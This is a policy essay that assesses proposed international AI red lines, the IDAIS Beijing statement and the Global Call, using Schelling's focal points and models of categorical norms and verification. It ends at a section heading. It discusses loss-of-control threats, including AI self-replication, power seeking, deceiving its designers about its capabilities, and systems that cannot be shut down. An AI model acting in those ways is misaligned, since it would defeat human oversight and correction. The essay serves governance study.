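# Proposed international red lines for AI, judged by salience and observability

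## Red lines, focal points and the two main proposals

In AI policy, a red line is a prohibition that its proposers intend to hold in all circumstances, with some response if anyone crosses it. Most regulation instead permits an activity on conditions. For example, a company may sell a medical device once it has tested the device well enough. Since 2024, scientists, former politicians and campaigners have proposed international red lines for AI because they think that some harms, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an advanced AI system, would spread across borders and might be irreversible.

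Two texts have shaped the discussion. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing in March 2024 that proposed five lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on lines by the end of 2026. Neither text is binding. Both are meant to lead to an agreement among competing governments that have little reason to take each other's word, so two properties of a line are especially important. Salience is how clearly the line stands out from the alternatives to everyone concerned. Observability is how well outsiders can tell whether someone has crossed it.

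### Focal points and the nuclear threshold

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and conflict, used to ask his students how they would meet a stranger in New York City the next day if the two had no way to agree on a place or time. According to the American Economic Association, many said they would wait under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. A library or a bar would work as well if both people went to the same one, but each chooses the station because each expects the other to choose it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that people who must coordinate expect each other to pick because it stands out to all of them. This depends on shared knowledge, since a visitor who has never heard of Grand Central would not think to wait there.

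Limits can be focal points too. The standard example of one that states keep largely without an agreement is the threshold between conventional and nuclear weapons. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) observed that no state had used a nuclear weapon in war for six decades, and he gave much of the credit to a convention that nobody had negotiated. By the end of the Eisenhower administration, engineers could build nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional bombs. The restraint covered those as well, so the size of the explosion does not explain it. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained of a "false distinction" and wanted to break it down, but President Johnson said in 1964 that "there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." Soviet officials denied throughout the 1960s that a war in Europe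 could stay non-nuclear, yet their government spent heavily on aircraft for conventional bombing, which would have been useless in a war that was bound to go nuclear. Schelling read that spending as tacit acceptance of the limit. He was careful about how much the record proves, because fear of retaliation gave the two superpowers a separate reason for restraint towards each other. He also did not know whether the tradition would have recovered if Truman or Nixon had broken it.

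Proponents of red lines for AI hope to reach a similar result in writing, and much faster: the Global Call allowed governments about fifteen months, whereas Johnson could appeal to nineteen years of restraint after Hiroshima.

### The Beijing statement of March 2024

Four computer scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting near Oxford in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The second meeting was in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, co-hosted it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to FAR.AI's report *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

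The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists about 25 signatories of the Beijing statement. Besides the four founders, they include the Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield, and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Signatories from Chinese industry include the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. No signatory gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as an affiliation. On the second day, the scientists presented their proposed red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the hosts' account of a private conversation and does not commit anyone to the red lines.

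The signatories opened IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with the Cold War, when, in their account, coordination among scientists and governments helped to avert a thermonuclear catastrophe. They then set out five lines, which they described as a list to build on at later meetings:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts, as well as making an exact copy.
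- Power seeking: no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions against biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
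- Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the lines above.

A plan for enforcement follows the list. Governments would immediately require developers to register AI models and training runs above a threshold of either capability or compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). The signatories put no figure on this threshold. Registration would let each government see which advanced systems exist on its territory and give it some means to stop them from spreading or operating. National regulators would adopt matching requirements. International audits would check each country's rules against the common standard, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets, the only concrete penalty in the plan. The signatories also asked developers and public funders to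 spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The most demanding part of the plan is the burden of proof. Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, and regulators would not have to show that a system is dangerous. These methods differ greatly in strength, since a test can only show that a system stayed within a line while being tested, whereas a proof would cover every case within its assumptions. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' views and not the OECD's, says that developers of today's large language models could "probably" not meet this burden. The post does not treat this as a reason to relax the rule. It compares AI developers with the operator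 of a nuclear plant, who must show an extraordinarily low probability of failure before starting the reactor, whether or not anyone yet knows how to build one that safe. On that reading, the burden of proof would restrict AI development more than any of the five lines, because it could halt systems that have never come near them.

Later dialogues added detail to parts of the plan. In Venice in September 2024, participants worked on enforcing the Beijing lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). They proposed that developers present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) before deploying any model above a capability threshold, that independent auditors check the safety cases, and that researchers find ways for states to verify one another's claims. Participants in Shanghai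 in July 2025 called for global, verifiable red lines on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The London meeting of 2026 shifted the emphasis to a nearer danger. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the scientists there warned that people with minimal technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The priorities Tsinghua lists from the declaration are mostly defensive, such as protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening the safeguards on advanced models.

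### The Global Call of September 2025

The Global Call drew support from well beyond computer science. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the UN's eightieth-anniversary meeting. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit; and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The launch press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations, with nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates among the individuals. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from November 2025, put the number of prominent signatories above 300. At least ten people, including Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Russell, signed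 both the Beijing statement and the Call.

Several signatories work at leading AI companies. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, who heads information security at Anthropic, signed at launch as individuals. In July 2026, the list of organisations on the Global Call for AI Red Lines site included the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, but not OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

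The Call is four paragraphs long. Its signatories list dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and warn that meaningful human control over AI will become harder to exert. They ask governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" that is operational, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Call does not use the word "extinction". In the comments on *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the launch post on the forum LessWrong, the organisers explained that the word would have kept most of the former heads of state and organisations from signing, and that policymakers found the loss of human control a more concrete idea.

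The text of the Call also contains no red lines. The organisers put their examples in a separate list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), where they note that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line and that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the central question was what the lines are. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the director of CeSIA and one of the lead organisers, replied that the Call was intentionally broad and that exact wording had to come from a dedicated negotiation. This is a reasonable way to build a coalition, but the signatures show only that several hundred prominent people want governments to draw lines, and any two of them might draw different ones. Press coverage blurred the difference between the Call and the FAQ examples from the start. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's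 Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) illustrated the demand with bans on using AI to launch nuclear weapons and on mass surveillance, both of which come from the FAQ.

The organisers argue that an agreement is feasible because even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. They may well be right about the interest, but governments would still have to settle on the same line, just as the two people in Schelling's New York problem both want to meet but still have to settle on the same place.

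The campaign's own plan also falls short of its deadline. The Call asks for an operational agreement by the end of 2026, but for that date the organisers suggest in the FAQ either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes the lines and invites negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement that starts negotiations on a treaty. Either step would only begin the work that the Call wants finished by then. Under the eventual treaty, the organisers envisage that national authorities would license and audit advanced systems and penalise violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, would check compliance independently.

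The campaign divides its examples into limits on uses, or how people and organisations may use AI systems, and limits on behaviours, which it describes as what the systems can do. It listed eight examples at launch and ten in the July 2026 copy.

| Campaign's heading | Example | What the line would prohibit | Change between launch and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear command and control | Handing launch authority, or critical command decisions, to AI systems | None |
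| Use | Lethal autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability | None |
| Use | Mass surveillance | Using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring | None |
| Use | Human impersonation | AI systems that lead users to believe they are dealing with a human | None |
| Use | Children's safety | Using AI to generate child sexual abuse material, or to manipulate minors covertly | New |
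| Use | Large-scale superhuman persuasion | Deploying systems that demonstrably out-persuade human experts and that someone uses to manipulate large populations | New |
| Behaviour | Malicious cyber use | Uncontrolled release of offensive cyber agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | Three minimum cases added |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help anyone develop such weapons, or that violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions | None |
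| Behaviour | Autonomous self-replication | Developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | None |
| Behaviour | Termination principle | Developing systems that nobody could shut down at once after losing meaningful control of them | None |

Between February and July 2026, the organisers expanded the FAQ but left the text of the Call unchanged. Some of the new material makes the examples more precise. Under cyberattacks, for instance, the FAQ now lists mass social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords and the like) that novices could carry out, attacks on well-defended infrastructure that an AI system conducts from start to finish, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. But a more precise example does not always set a fixed line. Whether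 an AI system finds flaws faster than defenders can repair them depends on the defenders, so a better-staffed repair team could move the line without any change in the AI. The entry on children departs further from the campaign's own definition of a red line as a prohibition on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". It asks companies to assess the impact of AI products for children before release and to monitor them afterwards, which are conditions on selling a product, as in ordinary product regulation.

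The two new uses match the results of workshops that the campaign held after the launch. The campaign reports that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at each of six workshops, held in five countries within six months: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This agreement is encouraging for the campaign, but it may not have been fully independent, because the campaign's organisers convened the workshops and participants could read the FAQ beforehand. The participants also agreed only on which areas are dangerous, which is much easier than agreeing where to draw a line within each one.

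The historical precedents changed as well. At launch the organisers cited, among others, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention had no provisions for verification and that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after signing. The organisers replied that they knew of the problem and would see whether they could add a caveat. By July 2026 the FAQ still listed the convention without one, but the organisers had added the Chemical Weapons Convention, which "went further" by setting up a verification body that has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. They had also added the treaties against landmines and against nuclear weapons, to argue that smaller states can conclude a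 binding ban while the largest military powers stay out. This is less reassuring for AI, since the most advanced systems come from companies in the United States and China.

### Limits on capability, conduct and use

All five Beijing lines state what no AI system should do or be, but their verbs differ, so different kinds of facts would count as crossing them.

The replication line is a capability line, meaning that it limits what a system is able to do. Its key words are "be able to copy or improve itself", so a system that could copy itself onto another server has crossed the line even if it never does so and nobody would ever ask it to. The cyberattack line is also a capability line. So is the deception line, which a system crosses if it is able to consistently hide how close it is to crossing one of the other lines.

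The power-seeking line uses the words "take actions", which makes it a conduct line, a limit on what a system does rather than what it is able to do. An AI agent with access to a company's servers and bank account may have ample means to extend its influence and still remain inside the line, as long as it does not use them.

The weapons line is harder to classify. "Substantially increase the ability of actors" describes an effect on people that specialists call uplift, meaning how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The same model might give a student a good deal of uplift and an experienced virologist almost none, so examining the model alone is not enough to tell whether it crosses the line. Read literally, the line also depends on access, because a model kept inside a laboratory does not increase the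 ability of anyone outside it. The line is therefore close to a capability line, but whether a system crosses it depends on who can use the system and what they already know. The second half of the line concerns violating the weapons conventions, which bind states and to which software cannot be a party. The sensible reading is that no one should use AI to violate them, which makes this half a use line, a limit on what people and states do with AI systems.

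Even the organisers of the Beijing meeting lost these distinctions when they summarised it. They wrote that the scientists wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that *can* replicate, improve, seek power or deceive. This drastically changes the red line on power seeking, because it would ban building a system that could seek power but doesn't, which the statement would permit. A great many capable agents might fall under that ban.

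The campaign's division into uses and behaviours does not solve the problem. The World Economic Forum (2025) had already divided red lines this way in March of that year, before the Call, with a reference to the Beijing statement. In the surveillance example in the post on the OECD's site, a limit on use forbids people to deploy AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, even though the system may be technically capable of it. A limit on behaviour requires developers to build systems that are unable to conduct such surveillance, even when a user instructs them to. However, in another of the post's examples of a limit on behaviour, a system must refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. Refusing is different from being unable, because a system that refuses may still have the knowledge, and someone who gets around the refusal may obtain it.

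The FAQ's examples of "behaviours" are mostly defined by capability, and they would bind developers. One is even called "cyber malicious use". The new persuasion example, listed under "uses", combines a capability with a use, since a violation would require both a system that out-persuades human experts and a person who uses it to manipulate a population. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) comes nearer to a workable division with its unacceptable "applications, capabilities and behaviors", which correspond fairly closely to use, capability and conduct.

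These types call for different evidence. Investigators have to test a system to learn whether it has crossed a capability line, usually with the cooperation of the company that built it, and they may find that it did so months earlier without any outward sign. Crossing a conduct line is an event that happens at a particular time and may leave records. For a use line, investigators have to find out what people did and sometimes who gave the order, which can be difficult even when everyone can see the result. Two governments might therefore both announce that they oppose self-replicating AI, with one meaning that no company may build a system with that ability and the other meaning only that no company may release one.

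## Three tests for a line that rivals can hold

Governments that agree on a danger still have to find a limit that each will keep while watching the others. Schelling (1980), in the reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, studied the hardest version of this problem, a war in which both sides want to avoid the worst outcome but cannot negotiate or would not trust an agreement. His work suggests three tests for a red line: whether it marks a difference in kind, whether every side places it at the same point and knows that the others do, and whether parties who distrust each other could detect a crossing. Governments negotiating over AI can also talk, sign a treaty and send inspectors, which raises the question of how much of his argument about wartime enemies applies to them.

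### Why "no gas" was easier to hold than "some gas"

The armies that fought each other in Europe during the Second World War did not use poison gas on the battlefield. Schelling regarded this as a largely tacit agreement and asked what other agreement the two sides could have reached without talking. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for defending forces, or only after a warning. He granted that some of these limits made sense and that many might have been fairer to both sides. But each leaves open how much gas is allowed, where and in what circumstances, and an army under attack would have had to guess how its enemy had answered those questions. With "no gas", neither side had to guess what the other meant. This mattered because if the two sides had failed to settle on the same limit at first, they might not have accepted any limit at all.

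All the European participants in the war had signed a treaty against gas, the Geneva Protocol of 1925. In a passage that appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling argued that the protocol does not by itself explain the restraint. It gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, enforced by the threat of retaliation with gas.

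The Korean War had several limits of the same type. The front could settle at the thirty-eighth parallel or at the peninsula's narrow "waist", because an army that stopped at either place gave no sign that it meant to go further. The United States used no atomic weapons, and Schelling thought the two sides would have found it much harder to agree on a maximum bomb size. In his Nobel lecture, he added that American aircraft never bombed air bases in China, and that Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, so that their raids formally began in North Korea. Touching down did not change the damage a raid could do, but it kept the raids within a rule that both air forces understood.

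These limits all mark a difference in kind, which often has little to do with the amount of harm. Schelling pointed out that a single company of American infantry fighting for Israel would look like a greater act of participation in a war than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use* summarises a survey experiment in which respondents judged military strikes that varied in expected civilian casualties, chance of success and type of weapon. They preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even if those strikes were somewhat less likely to succeed. But the type of weapon still affected their judgment when casualties and chance of success were the same. They objected least to cyberattacks, then to conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons, and most to nuclear weapons.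 This is evidence about public attitudes more than about what governments would do, but it suggests that a red line on cyberattacks could draw on much less existing revulsion than one on biological weapons.

Even "no gas" was open to challenge. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) examines General George Marshall's 1945 proposal to use chemical weapons against the Japanese, and argues that a taboo can stop restraining individuals when it conflicts with another norm they accept. Schelling's evidence is also selective, because he mostly chose limits that had held and reasoned back to their features. He claimed only to show where enemies should look for a limit, not how likely they are to find one.

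### Why limits of degree invite the next step

Schelling argued that a negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can plausibly stop at 50, but one who retreats to 49 will lead the other side to expect further concessions. Similarly, a retreating army can make a stand at a river. If it gives up the river, neither side has a reason to expect it to stop at any particular field beyond it.

Opponents of new kinds of nuclear explosion used this reasoning for decades. The neutron bomb was a small nuclear weapon designed to kill people with radiation while doing comparatively little damage to buildings. Its opponents feared that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use a larger bomb, blurring the distinction between nuclear and conventional war. The United States did not put it into production under President Carter. The decisive argument against "peaceful" nuclear explosions,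 which engineers had proposed for digging canals and harbours, was that they would accustom the world to nuclear explosions. In both cases the critics focused on the least harmful uses because those were the most likely to erode the line.

A government that dislikes a limit can also deliberately weaken it. John Foster Dulles and Admiral Radford discussed using atomic bombs to save the besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Schelling cites the historian McGeorge Bundy's suggestion that they also wanted to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable, so that the taboo would not get in their way on a later, more important occasion.

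Gradual steps also weaken threats. If a state can retaliate only in one large blow, its rival can advance a little at a time and never do anything that would justify the blow. Schelling's remedy was to divide the threat too. For example, a donor's threat to end all aid over any misuse is hard to believe, because ending the aid would hurt both the donor and the recipient. The donor is more credible if it cuts the aid slightly after each small misuse, and after the first few cuts the recipient knows that the rest will follow.

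A limit of degree could therefore work if someone can observe each step and impose a penalty of matching size. The Beijing statement has no such scale of penalties, and few governments would cut a major economy off from global markets because one AI system was slightly more capable than the rules allowed. The statement would need either smaller penalties or lines for which a single crossing would clearly justify a large penalty.

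### How well people find the same point

Schelling tested his ideas on a sample he admitted was unscientific, asking respondents to match each other's answers without communicating. When he asked them to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When he asked them to mark one of sixteen squares in a grid, 24 out of 41 chose the upper left corner, where random choice would have put two or three people. A focal point also had to be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house met, whereas the four who went to a crossroads each chose a different one.

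Schelling then made the stakes unequal. In one version of heads or tails, the first player would receive $3 and the second $2 if both chose heads, and the reverse if both chose tails. Heads was the choice of 16 of the 22 first players and 15 of the 22 second players, even though the second players would have earned more if both had chosen tails. In another game, each of three players held one of the letters A, B and C, and all three had to write the letters in the same order. The player whose letter came first would receive $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Of the 16 people who held C, 14 wrote A, B, C and so put themselves last. He concluded that a disadvantaged party often accepts an unfavourable focal point because it expects everyone else to choose it.

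By the same figures, two people paired at random would match about 75 per cent of the time when heads and tails paid the same, but only about 58 per cent when one side gained a dollar more. The samples are small, so chance could explain the difference. But if a dollar can weaken a focal point, governments with billions of dollars or a military lead at stake may find it much harder to accept a line that burdens them more than their rivals. A limit on the size of AI training runs, for example, would bind the country with the most computing power first. Its government might still accept the limit if it feared an unrestrained race more, but it would have a reason to propose a different one.

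Outsiders can help create a focal point. In one of Schelling's games, one person had found $16 that another had lost, and the two could not agree on how to divide it. A respected mediator suggested a $5 reward for the finder, told each that he had made the same suggestion to the other, and left. All 15 respondents wrote down the mediator's figures. Scientists who publish a list of red lines are in a similar position to the mediator, since a government can reject the list but cannot easily pretend not to have seen it. Competing lists would reduce this advantage. Schelling also asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax, and most chose shares in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split instead. The extra information gave them more ways to justify a division, which made it harder to guess which one the other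 person would pick.

### When it pays to respond to a crossing

Suppose that two states have promised to impose sanctions on anyone who crosses a red line. If both do so, the sanctions work and each state gains *a*. If only one does, it loses *b*, because it gives up trade while the violator buys elsewhere. A state that does nothing neither gains nor loses. Let *q* be the chance that the other state will join in. If both intend to keep their promise, this is the chance that the other state also saw a crossing. A state that imposes sanctions can expect *qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*, which is greater than zero only if

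*q* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, *q* must exceed 0.75. A state that is certain of a violation will therefore do nothing if it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its partner missed it. The model assumes that each state would rather join in than let the other act alone. A state that could benefit from its partner's sanctions without imposing its own might stay out however clear the evidence was.

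*Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) uses a more general version of this game to explain why so many norms depend on categories, even when the harm they are meant to prevent is a matter of degree. One example is a rule to punish any government that kills more than 1 per cent of its civilians. Each state separately estimates the share killed, with some error, and is supposed to act if its estimate is above 1 per cent. A state whose estimate is exactly 1 per cent has no reason to think that its partner's is higher rather than lower, so *q* is 0.5. That is below 0.75, so the state holds back.

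At first this affects only borderline cases, but the partner can foresee it. Suppose that every error of up to 0.2 percentage points in either direction is equally likely, and that the states begin with no idea of the true figure. *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, by Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues, derives the probabilities for this case. They imply that if the partner acts at 1 per cent, a state needs an estimate of about 1.12 per cent before *q* reaches 0.75. A partner that expects the state to wait for 1.12 per cent will wait for about 1.23 per cent, and so on upwards until neither would act on any estimate. More accurate estimates would make each step smaller but would not stop the process, because *q* is 0.5 at the cutoff however small the errors are. If the loss from acting alone were smaller than the gain from joint action, the cutoff would move down instead, and the states would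 end up punishing everything. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread and a few members tried new cutoffs. In the end, either everyone always imposed sanctions or nobody ever did.

A rule against chemical weapons works differently, because each state asks only whether the government used them at all. In Hoffman and colleagues' numerical example, a violation happens 20 per cent of the time and each state's investigators are wrong 5 per cent of the time. A state whose investigators find chemical residue can then be 79 per cent sure that its partner's investigators found it too. This is just enough for a state that needs to be 75 per cent sure, and there are no intermediate values between "used" and "not used" for it to hesitate over.

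A difference in kind is not enough, however. If violations happened only 2 per cent of the time and the error rate stayed at 5 per cent, the same formula would put *q* at about 0.30. This is because most positive findings would be mistakes, and the two states would seldom make the same mistake. Neither would then act on its own evidence. A public event avoids this problem. If both states watch the same explosion, and each knows that the other is watching, *q* is close to 1.

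### What each side knows about the other

An event can be well known without being public in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each thinks only she knows. If one student says so aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that everyone knows. Philosophers call the first situation mutual knowledge and the second common knowledge.

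*Common Knowledge and State-Dependent Equilibria* (Dalkiran, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) works out how much of this shared knowledge a coordinated response needs. Players who normally do nothing can switch to another action only if each is confident enough that the situation has changed, confident enough that the others are confident of it, and so on without end. The confidence required depends on the payoffs, and is 75 per cent in the sanctions example. Dalkiran and colleagues apply this to a rising academic star whose first paper hides its lack of insight behind difficult mathematics. Nearly everyone in the field can see through it, but nobody wants to be the only one who fails to invite him to a conference. The invitations may continue if each person has only a private estimate of how many colleagues have noticed, even a very accurate one, but they can stop if someone publicly announces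 how bad the paper is.

Several intelligence services might each secretly detect the same violation of a red line and still do nothing, because none of them knows what the others have seen. Announcing the evidence jointly could lead them to act, even if the announcement added no new facts about the violator.

### When a cutoff can hold

Cutoffs do hold in some related models. Economists study bank runs and currency crises using global games, in which people with slightly different private information have to guess what others will do. According to Dalkiran and colleagues' account of this literature, such models predict a single level of economic weakness at which a currency collapses or a bank run begins. In these models, the weakness itself changes what people gain by acting. For example, the closer a bank is to failure, the more a depositor gains by withdrawing, whatever other depositors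 do. In the basic sanctions game, by contrast, a worse violation does not make sanctions more rewarding.

Hoffman and colleagues therefore added a benefit from sanctions that grows with the seriousness of the violation. If it grows steeply enough, one cutoff can hold, but the payoffs determine where it lies, so negotiators cannot choose it. This seems realistic for a very dangerous AI system. Governments might well respond once the danger became great enough, whatever the agreed number was, and might ignore a system that had only just passed that number.

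Coarse measurement can also help a cutoff hold. If investigators report in steps, and a state's reading may be wrong by one step either way, Hoffman and colleagues find that a cutoff can hold as long as the required confidence is between about 33 and 67 per cent. With errors of up to two steps on a scale twice as fine, the range shrinks to between 40 and 60 per cent. The 75 per cent in the sanctions example lies outside both ranges. *Coordination on a Grid*, a working paper, gives a similar result, but a range of cutoffs can become stable when two parties have a real chance of receiving exactly the same coarse report. The parties then also need a focal point to settle on one.

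The main result does not depend on sanctions alone. Yan, Mathew and Boyd (2023), in *"Doing what others do" does not stabilize continuous norms*, studied how differences between the norms of human populations persist. Earlier models had shown that conformity could preserve almost any local custom, but they allowed only a few versions of each custom. Yan, Mathew and Boyd found that conformity did not stabilise continuously varying norms in the same way.

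A simpler explanation for some of the pattern may be that people notice, remember and describe categories more easily than quantities. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it fully explains the pattern, because people also keep to categorical norms when they deliberate carefully over high stakes. For example, Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would be more effective or humane than conventional weapons at Iwo Jima, but the United States did not use it there.

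### The objection from arbitrary numbers in treaties

Some treaties nevertheless set numerical limits that mark no difference in kind. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, although a missile that flies 499 kilometres is much like one that flies 501. The two superpowers still agreed on this limit and inspected each other's compliance, so AI negotiators might need only a clear text and good inspectors, whether or not their red lines stand out.

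The objection is partly right. In the model, a cutoff unravels because each state has its own private reading and has to guess what the other will do. Hoffman and colleagues note that a cutoff can hold if states commit in advance to act, or if they meet and review all the estimates together. They give the example of a rule that Harvard students may wear flip-flops only when a large digital thermometer overlooking Harvard Square shows at least 95 degrees. Everyone can read the same display, so the rule can work even though 95 is an arbitrary number. A cutoff can also work when a single authority enforces it. The US Environmental Protection Agency can sue a company over pollution above a set level without wondering whether another agency will join in. National regulators could use numerical limits on AI for the same reason, even if an alliance of governments would struggle to enforce them.

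So inspection can replace a difference in kind, but only if the parties share the results. An inspector who reports to both sides serves the same purpose as the thermometer. If two intelligence agencies keep their estimates of a rival's AI system secret, they are like the two states with private readings, however precisely a treaty sets the limit.

The INF number did less than the objection suggests. It only defined a class of missiles, of which each side could keep none, so inspectors who found even one would not have had to decide how many were too many. Negotiators can also use a number elsewhere to define a category and then ban everything in it, but this works best for objects that stay in their category. A missile model's range is fairly stable, whereas developers can improve an AI system after its release.

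Salience also affects which numbers negotiators choose. Schelling observed that long bargaining over complicated formulas often ends with something very simple. Governments considered many ways to share the costs of the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which provided aid after the Second World War, and settled on 1 per cent of each country's gross national product. The United States had favoured that formula, so American influence may explain much of the result. Even so, negotiators had a reason to stop at a round number rather than at 1.1 per cent.

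A signed treaty does not guarantee enforcement. In his Nobel lecture, Schelling remarked that tacit conventions can be harder to destroy than explicit ones, because they exist "in potentially recalcitrant minds rather than on destructible paper." A government can withdraw from a treaty more easily than it can make other governments stop regarding nuclear weapons as different from other weapons. The proposed AI lines do not yet have shared inspections or binding penalties, so they depend more on salience than the INF limits did.

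### The tests and their ratings

The first test is whether the line marks a difference in kind or only one of degree. A line rates well if a single clear instance would count as a crossing, without anyone having to decide how much is too much. Words such as "substantially" and "unduly" lower the rating because they make part of the line a matter of degree.

The second test, mutual recognition, is whether rival governments would place the line at the same spot and know that the others do. Agreeing that a subject is dangerous is not enough. A line also does worse on this test if it burdens one government much more than another, because the more burdened government has a reason to argue for a different spot and its rivals know this.

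Together, these two tests measure a line's salience. The third test, checkability, measures its observability, meaning whether parties who do not trust each other could detect a crossing or obtain proof of one. Schelling noticed that many promises fail this test. Someone who buys a vote in a secret election cannot see how the voter voted, so the buyer may have to base payment on whether the candidate wins. The voter is then paid for a win even if he did not vote for the candidate. Negotiators can likewise replace an invisible limit with a visible one, but the visible one may be a poor guide to what they care about.

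| Test | Strong | Partial | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in kind | Any instance is a crossing | Clear cases differ in kind, but the boundary depends on degree | The line only separates more from less |
| Mutual recognition | Governments place the line at the same spot and know that the others do | They agree on the clear cases and dispute the rest | They read the line differently, or cannot tell how others read it |
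| Checkability | Outsiders could detect a crossing, or inspectors could prove one to all sides | Detection needs the violator's cooperation, or comes only after the event | Outsiders could not reliably tell whether a crossing had happened |

A strong rating on one test cannot make up for a weak one on another, because a weakness on any of the three can leave a government unsure whether others will respond. The ratings also do not measure how much harm a line prevents. When President Obama considered military action over Syria's use of chemical weapons, critics asked why he had done so little while the Syrian government killed roughly 100,000 civilians by other means. Hoffman and colleagues reply that the norm against chemical weapons is a poor proxy for protecting civilians, but is easier to sustain than a norm against killing too many civilians. Negotiators over AI face the same choice when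 the line that is easiest to hold does not closely match the danger they fear most.

The ban on using nuclear weapons in war is strong on all three tests. Any nuclear explosion would count, governments have recognised the threshold for decades, and nobody could hide an attack. A limit of "some gas" would be weak on the first two, even though soldiers could easily detect the gas. Schelling's other example, a government's promise to stimulate exports "as much as possible", is weak on all three because it has no definite limit, each side can interpret it differently, and export figures depend on many things besides the government's effort.

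## Autonomous replication and self-improvement

The scientists who met in Beijing put self-replication and self-improvement into a single red line. A system that could do both without people might spread and become more capable at the same time. But replication has a much clearer threshold, because a second copy of a system is either running somewhere or it is not. Improvement is gradual, and AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, with the models doing a growing share of the work.

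### What counts as a copy

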